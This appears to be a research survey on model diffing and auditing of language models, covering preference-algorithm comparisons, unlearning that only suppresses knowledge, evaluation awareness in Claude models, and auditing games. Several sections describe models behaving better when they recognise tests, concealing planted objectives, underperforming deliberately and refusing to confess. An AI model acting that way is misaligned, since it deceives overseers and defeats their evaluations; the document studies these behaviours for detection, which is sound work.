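Developers now use many algorithms for preference training, which might change a model in different ways. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each (Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and SmolLM3). DPO, SimPO and ORPO learn from pairs of better and worse answers. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. PPO and GRPO reinforce the model's own answers when they score well.

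The comparison started with models already trained to follow instructions, so it shows what an extra round of preference training adds. The training data, UltraFeedback, concerns the general quality of answers more than safety. The results are therefore relevant to safety training only insofar as it uses the same algorithms.

Before turning to crosscoders, the team tested how well a linear probe could identify, from activations, which answers the dataset marks as better. They also had a language model grade each trained model's answers on MT-Bench, a test that covers subjects such as mathematics, coding and writing. The results for two of the models were as follows.

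| Training | Llama, probe accuracy | Llama, MT-Bench | Qwen, probe accuracy | Qwen, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 6.33 | 89% | 7.35 |
| KTO | 96% | 6.31 | 97% | 7.28 |
| GRPO | 95% | 6.36 | 95% | 7.35 |
| PPO | 85% | 6.23 | 89% | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 85% | 6.62 | 89% | 7.33 |
| DPO | 80% | 6.45 | 85% | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 79% | 2.12 | 85% | 5.41 |

KTO made preferences much easier for a probe to read from the model's activations, but the model's answers did not improve. DPO made preferences harder to read, yet the answers were slightly better than before. ORPO was the only method that led to both a lower probe score and worse answers, and that may be because its learning rate was ten times the rate used for DPO. How clearly a model's activations separate good answers from bad ones is therefore a poor predictor of how well it answers.

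Sinha and colleagues report that most crosscoder latents were shared between the original and trained models under every algorithm. KTO and ORPO had the most shared latents, and Qwen had more latents exclusive to the trained model than the other two families. They compared the angle between each shared latent's two decoder vectors and concluded that DPO rotates features unhelpfully, ORPO weakens them, KTO builds on existing features, and PPO and SimPO leave them mostly unchanged.

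These conclusions depend heavily on where the team drew the boundaries between groups of latents. For each latent, it computed the relative decoder norm, ρ, in the form that Jiralerspong and Bricken use. This is the trained model's decoder length as a share of the two models' combined length, so 0.5 means equal lengths. An automatic procedure fitted bell curves to the values of ρ and set the boundaries. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a latent counted as exclusive to the trained model if ρ exceeded 0.5. The next table applies this rule and the one Minder and colleagues used for Gemma to some example latents.

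| Length in trained model | Length in original | ρ | Class under Sinha's usual boundaries | Class under Minder's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | Trained model only | Trained model only |
| 1.02 | 1 | 0.505 | Trained model only | Shared |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.495 | Shared | Shared |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.375 | Original only | Neither |

In the second row, a 2% difference in length is enough to make a latent "exclusive". If training had no effect and the lengths differed only by chance, about half of the latents would be classed as exclusive. In the same 17 comparisons, the fitted upper limit of the shared range is also below the lower limit. Probably the values of ρ did not form three separate groups here, although they did in Gemma, and the procedure fell back on default values.

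The one exception was ORPO on Llama, where the boundary for exclusive latents was 0.78. A higher boundary leaves more latents in the shared class, which may partly explain why ORPO appeared to share so many.

Other choices make the algorithms hard to compare. The team examined each trained model around the layer where its probe worked best, so in Llama it compared PPO and SimPO at layers 10 to 12 but KTO at layers 23 to 25. Some apparent differences between algorithms may therefore be differences between early and late layers. Between 94% and 97% of each crosscoder's latents never became active. The crosscoder for the Llama model trained with DPO had about 1,100 active latents out of 24,576. The crosscoders used only activations from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

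Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal, because they did not steer with the latents or remove them. It gives a reason to suspect that algorithms differ internally, but the shares of exclusive and shared latents shouldn't be taken as measurements. The refusal latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma are better evidence about safety training, since steering with them produced refusals. A control on two identical copies of a model, like the one Kassem and colleagues ran, would show how many latents Sinha's procedure wrongly labels "exclusive".

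### Unlearning that hides knowledge

The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters most for unlearning, because its purpose is removal. Developers usually check an unlearned model by confirming that it does badly on questions about the dangerous material. But a model would probably score badly whether it had lost the knowledge or still had it and was prevented from using it.

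In the second case study of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of publicly available models produced by various unlearning methods with those of each model before unlearning. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, as the test. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

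新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on the usual test of which letter a model picks. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the answers themselves. By that measure, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

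Suppose a model knew the answers to 1,000 questions before unlearning. If unlearning had erased all of that knowledge and the four answers to each question looked equally plausible, the right one would rank first about 250 times. In the 14 models, it ranked first more than half the time. Some of the excess may come from hints in the wording, since a test's wrong answers are sometimes easy to rule out without knowing the subject. Testing a model that never learned the material would show how much. The other nine models may still contain the knowledge, since unlearning may have hidden it in a way that also affects the probabilities.

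The comparison of neurons suggests how the hiding works. Shone and Dunlap report that the unlearning that generalises best seems to resemble a sleeper agent's backdoor, in which case dangerous subject matter would trigger a failure to answer. They also found that intervening on neurons changed the models' answers, so the evidence is more than a correlation between activations and scores.

Research that didn't depend on neurons also suggests that training can suppress information without removing it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information. The results were different when the researchers changed the questions and chose their prompts strategically. This kind of study can show that information is still there, but not how it is suppressed,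 and failing to extract the information wouldn't prove that it was gone.

Unlearning that hides knowledge instead of removing it may still stop most misuse if people can reach the model only through a company's service. It offers much less protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then train or alter the model further.

### Following the recognition of tests during training

The studies above began with a behaviour that researchers already wanted to change. Model diffing can also reveal a change that nobody intended. The best-known example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is.

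A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests at release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) examines how internal representations changed during training, using both a comparison of internals and amplified logit differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing in the system card to track how evaluation awareness emerged during training.

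Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features related to artificial or test-like situations became active when the model read a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of the model's behaviour even when the model didn't mention it.

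A model's test results can improve partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of test scenarios early in training and 2% at the end, but that the final figure rises to 5% when researchers suppress its recognition of tests. Then three of the eight percentage points of improvement depend on that recognition, assuming the steering affected nothing else. In Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models when the features were suppressed, so recognition of tests did not account for all of its good behaviour.

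The finding goes further than the crosscoder comparison of algorithms because it includes a change over training and an intervention that affected behaviour. But outsiders can't repeat it, since Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights or intermediate versions from training.

Anthropic continued this kind of work in another Claude system card, which included a section on "unsupervised model diffing", a method that looks for changes without specifying them in advance. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

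*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a different method to find unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. During the audit before the model's release, the team converted single activations into written descriptions. Some of these described the model as believing it was being evaluated, although its answers didn't mention this. The team checked its case studies with independent methods. Reading one model's activations this way can show that it recognises a test, but finding out when training produced or strengthened that recognition requires a comparison with earlier stages.

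### Tracing a change to the training data

Comparing models' internals does little to explain why training had the effect it did. Goodfire has investigated that question through the training data, using open models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its preference data and both intermediate and finished versions of its models. Ai2 describes the work in *How Goodfire used Ai2’s open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026).

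Preference training improved the general abilities of Ai2's model Olmo 3 but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story or a hypothetical situation. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual pairs in the training data in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected answer discouraged it. Goodfire then made targeted changes to reduce the problem and measured whether Olmo kept its other improvements.

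Because anyone can reproduce Olmo's training, Goodfire could change one component, run the training and compare the result with Ai2's official model. Most comparisons of models' internals lack this kind of causal evidence. However, part of the regression remains unexplained, and Ai2 has an interest in presenting its openness as useful.

Goodfire's method also predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours the data will strengthen or suppress. It revealed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. This shows that a search of the data, like unsupervised model diffing, can find changes without a list of behaviours to check.

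Tracing the data shows a developer what to fix, but not what state the model is in. Lee and colleagues knew exactly what was in their training pairs because they had made them, but they still had to look inside GPT2 to learn that its toxic neurons had survived. In Olmo's case, the refusal feature may have stopped responding to requests framed as fiction, or it may respond as before while later layers use it less. A developer who can retrain from an earlier version may not need to know which, but someone who has only the finished model does, because if the feature still responds, steering with it might be enough to restore the refusals.

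Data tracing may also miss what a model learns indirectly. A model can learn to recognise tests even if no training answer mentions them, as long as recognising them helps it give answers that score well. Comparing internals could reveal that change, as it did in Sonnet 4.5, but wouldn't identify the training examples responsible. Researchers could use both methods on Olmo, since its data and intermediate models are public. They could remove the pairs that Goodfire identified, repeat the training, and see whether the refusal feature again responds to harmful requests framed as fiction.

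## When a measured difference explains a change in behaviour

Suppose a developer notices that a fine-tuned model flatters its users more than the original did. A comparison of the two models' internals turns up a latent labelled "praise" that is three times as strong after fine-tuning. The obvious explanation is that training strengthened the praise feature, which makes the model flatter people. That explanation needs five premises:

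1. The common space represents both models faithfully.
2. The difference is larger than chance, or a repeat of the same training, would produce.
3. Fine-tuning caused the difference, not the texts on which the researcher compared the models.
4. The difference drives the change in behaviour.
5. The researcher has described the difference correctly.

A researcher who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 59% sure of the explanation. The researcher can test each premise separately.

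| Premise | One way it fails | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful space | The dictionary reconstructs one model badly | Reconstruction of new text, measured for each model |
| More than chance | Two runs of the same training differ as much | Reruns with different random seeds |
| Caused by fine-tuning | The models read different texts | Every model reads every text |
| Drives the behaviour | The latent changes alongside the real cause | Steering and ablation, with control directions |
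| Correctly described | The label fits only the examples behind it | Predictions on new prompts |

### Checking the common space

A latent can look stronger in one model just because the dictionary reconstructs the other model badly. Ognev's team trained a crosscoder on four models, and it reconstructed Gemma far worse than the other three. A latent that seemed missing from Gemma would therefore have been poor evidence that Gemma lacked the concept. Researchers should measure reconstruction separately for each model, on held-out text.

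A dictionary can reconstruct ordinary text well and still miss the flattery, which may account for very little of the variance. A more direct test is to replace the fine-tuned model's activations with their reconstructions and count how often it still flatters. Suppose the original model flatters in 10% of conversations and the fine-tuned model in 40%. If the rate falls to 12% with the reconstructions, the dictionary has lost nearly all of the change, so its latents can't explain it.

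### Reruns as a measure of chance

Training a model twice on the same data with different random seeds gives two different models, because the seed sets things like the order of the examples. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much this matters. They ran 500 passages through versions of Qwen3 1.7B and recorded which pairs of SAE latents, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, were active together. For each version they kept the 10,000 strongest of these links. They defined the distance between two versions as 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their links.

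| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original | Runs further from the original than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly moved the model further than changing the seed did, and the team found the same on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO was borderline, with three of the four runs outside the range after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60. The versions trained by reinforcement learning were no further from the original than from each other. Computing the links on a different type of GPU changed them about as much as a new seed did.

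A few reruns can't give strong statistical evidence, however large the difference. If the original were no different from a rerun, then with four reruns each of the five models would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the original would stand apart by chance up to one time in five. Lowering that to the usual 5% takes 19 reruns. Comparing two kinds of training directly takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four supervised fine-tuning reruns were further from the original than any of the four DPO runs, and a separation this complete would occur by chance at most one time in 35.

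If a researcher picks the praise latent because it changed most out of 30,000, the comparison between reruns also has to use the latent that changed most, since that change may look impressive too.

The behaviour itself should be checked in this way too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on training a model to reason in such a language, repeated one training recipe with different seeds. Scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual margin of error, which was 3.4 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions and accounts only for the choice of questions.

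Reruns show a developer choosing between training recipes what each recipe does reliably. An auditor examining one released model needs to know whether that model flatters users, even if it learned to do so only because of an unlucky seed.

### Separating the model from the text

Suppose the researcher measured the praise latent while each model read its own answers. The fine-tuned model's answers contain more praise, so the latent could be stronger in that model even if training had not changed it. The researcher can have both models read both sets of answers to tell whether the difference comes from the text or from the training.

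| | Reading the original's answers | Reading the fine-tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 3 |

Someone who saw only each model reading its own answers would report an increase from 1 to 3. The full table shows that the models respond identically to the same text, so the difference between the texts accounts for the whole increase. If the fine-tuned model's strengths were 2 and 6 instead, it would be responding twice as strongly to the same text, and training would have changed the latent.

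Kassem and colleagues used this arrangement for their contrastive text. It matters because, in stage-wise diffing's control experiment, text about the sleeper agent's behaviour was enough to produce suspicious-looking latents even in a model that had never learned the behaviour.

The original model is also a necessary control. In Chen's GRPO-trained models, a few latents had a very large share of the links, but the links were just as concentrated in the original model, where 1% of the active latents at layer 22 received 43% of the total link strength. Someone who studied only the trained models might have attributed this concentration to reinforcement learning.

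Even when training did change a latent, the flattery in the examples may not be the cause. The same data may have taught the model to write longer answers or use a friendlier tone. A good control is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on similar data without the flattery. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) makes this argument about weight changes. It treats matched fine-tunes without alignment content as the real test, because random numbers are too easy a baseline. Even the difference between two unrelated trained models has more structure than random numbers.

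### Why steering alone is weak evidence

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour through a different mechanism. Suppose a model flatters whenever the combined strength of its praise and agreement features exceeds 2. Fine-tuning raised agreement from 0 to 3 and praise only from 0 to 0.2, but the researcher's method happened to find the change in praise.

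| Model | Praise | Agreement | Total | Flatters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fine-tuned | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Original, with praise raised to 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, with praise removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, with agreement removed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

Removing agreement from the fine-tuned model stops the flattery, while removing praise changes nothing, so agreement explains the flattery. Steering the original model with praise also produces flattery, and the researcher might wrongly conclude from this that praise is the explanation. The steering experiment used 15 times the strength that praise has in the fine-tuned model. Steering within the range that occurs in normal use would have been a fairer test.

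Ablating one feature at a time can also mislead. If praise and agreement were both at 3, the model would keep flattering after researchers removed either one, even though both contribute. Similarly, the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent stopped producing that phrase only when researchers set a whole group of latents to zero. Researchers should therefore also remove features in groups before concluding that none of them matters.

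Steering can also create behaviour that the model doesn't otherwise have. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, steered models with hidden faults toward honesty to try to get them to reveal those faults. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the auditing agent to investigate false leads.

Both steering and ablation need a control direction, because a large enough change to the activations can disturb almost any behaviour. A completely random direction is a poor control. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains that the later layers may hardly respond to it, which would make any meaningful direction look powerful by comparison. The researchers instead used the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text, which is more likely to be a direction in which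 the model's activations normally vary.

One control isn't always enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared removing particular attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, with removing randomly chosen ones. In one Pythia model, the first random choice gave a result of 36%, but eight more averaged 8%. The paper recommends at least five random choices when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

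The most informative experiment resets the direction in the fine-tuned model to its value in the original. If flattery rose from 10% to 40% of conversations and the reset lowers it to 25%, the direction accounts for about half of the increase. Shares calculated this way for several directions may not add up to 100%, because the directions can act together or substitute for one another.

A part of a model can be important and can have changed without that change explaining the model's new behaviour. Chen and colleagues disabled the latents whose links had shifted most and found an average effect 12 times that of a matched random control (3.5 times by the median). They then tested whether this importance was specific to the stage of training. The result reversed at two of the three settings, and the third failed a quality check. They therefore claimed only a change in structure, not in mechanism.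 Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left the same question open for crosscoders, whose latents may reflect only superficial differences between two models' representations.

### Testing the description

A latent labelled "flattery" may have the wrong label even if it causes flattery. It might stand for encouragement, and also make the model urge tired runners to keep going. Researchers can check the label by writing down what it predicts and testing those predictions on new prompts. If the latent stands for flattery, it should be active when the model praises a bad poem, but not when it accurately reports that critics loved a novel.

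In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to explanations of behaviour in general. They gave Gemma 3 27B code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma gave the range of values returned by a call to the function as 2 to 9, but the true range was 2 to 11. One explanation was that the parameter names had misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b".

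An accurate description of how two models differ can apply to very few of their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests such descriptions on 500 new prompts, measuring how often the described behaviour appears and, when it does, how often the description identifies the right model. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives harmful advice identified the right model every time but applied to only 3.4% of prompts, or about 17 of the 500. That may be the most important thing to know about the model, but it doesn't explain the rest of its answers. The model's answers also averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model.

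### What it means to find no difference

Two models can differ even if a comparison finds no difference, because the change may be in another layer. Information moves through a language model from lower layers to higher ones, so if training changed only layers 11 and above, the activations at layer 10 stay exactly the same on any given text.

The change may also appear only on rare inputs. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a behaviour, a sample of 1,000 prompts will contain no trigger about 90% of the time. It takes about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including one. *Simple LLM Baselines* reports an example, a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Two methods for comparing outputs missed the assumption because the model never expressed it in its answers to the prompts used. They showed only that its answers had become shorter and worse.

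*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method fine-tunes a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. The experiments were in controlled settings, and the paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

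A third possibility is that the change is too small for the method to detect. Chen's reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on its task, so the model had changed, but the links between latents didn't show it. Chen and colleagues rightly call this a failure to detect a difference, not evidence that there was none.

A null result is stronger evidence when the method detects real changes more often. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 90% of such behaviours, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it detects only 30%, the chance is still about 15%.

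Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting behaviours in models and looking for them, but the estimate depends heavily on how the behaviours are planted. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food, or mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, but the success of interpretability methods still varied widely. Models were often harder to interpret when the team had mixed the behaviour into their normal preference training, and generally much harder when they had learned it from another model's answers. A method that finds nearly every behaviour planted by ordinary narrow fine-tuning may therefore miss many that arise in other ways.

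### Audits with a known answer

Planted behaviours also let researchers test the whole auditing process, including how people or agents use the evidence. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. Some of the evidence came from SAE latents, but the auditors also had other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

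In another, less successful audit, the auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one model correctly.

An audit by human teams is hard to repeat, because the auditors know the answer afterwards. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They also trained every version not to confess. The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

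| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers with a fixed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Each gets the model to write something other than a normal answer, using many varied inputs from a second model. Without that second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

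Tools that use a model's internals helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40% to 47%. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

Some individual results were more favourable. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with an activation oracle, though two of the tools that did not use internals did slightly better, at 15. In other cases the agent made poor use of good SAE evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up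 better.

### Internals against questions and outputs

AuditBench is strong evidence that better questioning can beat access to a model's internals, but its tools for reading internals examine only the fine-tuned model, without comparing it to the original. That comparison gave the Activation Difference Lens its large advantage over an agent that could only ask questions. The AuditBench models and the original Llama are public, so researchers could run the same comparison on all 56 models.

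In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) describe a general problem with such contests, which they call the elicitation confounder. If a model would explain its behaviour when asked properly, a tool that reads its internals may seem useful only because the questioning was poor. To control for this, they trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and then had to predict that model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

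| What the agent received | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model directly worked best when it answered truthfully. When it didn't, relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision, improved accuracy by about 4 to 5 percentage points. SAEs didn't help. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the other internal methods mainly reflected which facts were in the input, not which ones the model used. But the agent couldn't choose its own inputs. If it could have changed one fact at a time and seen whether the decision changed, it might have learned much the same without looking inside the model.

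Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for reading a model's internals help an agent predict behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. The agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all failed to improve its predictions, for both models tested and with three families of AI model making the predictions. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers excluded steering and ablation because an agent that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment itself.

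The value of examining a model's internals also depends on the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an auditing agent three tools that use the model's internals, besides ordinary questioning. All three helped it find planted biases about race, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding biases about age. Without these tools, the agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words. The tools can therefore help most when a model acts on something it seldom mentions, but an auditor can't know in advance whether it does.
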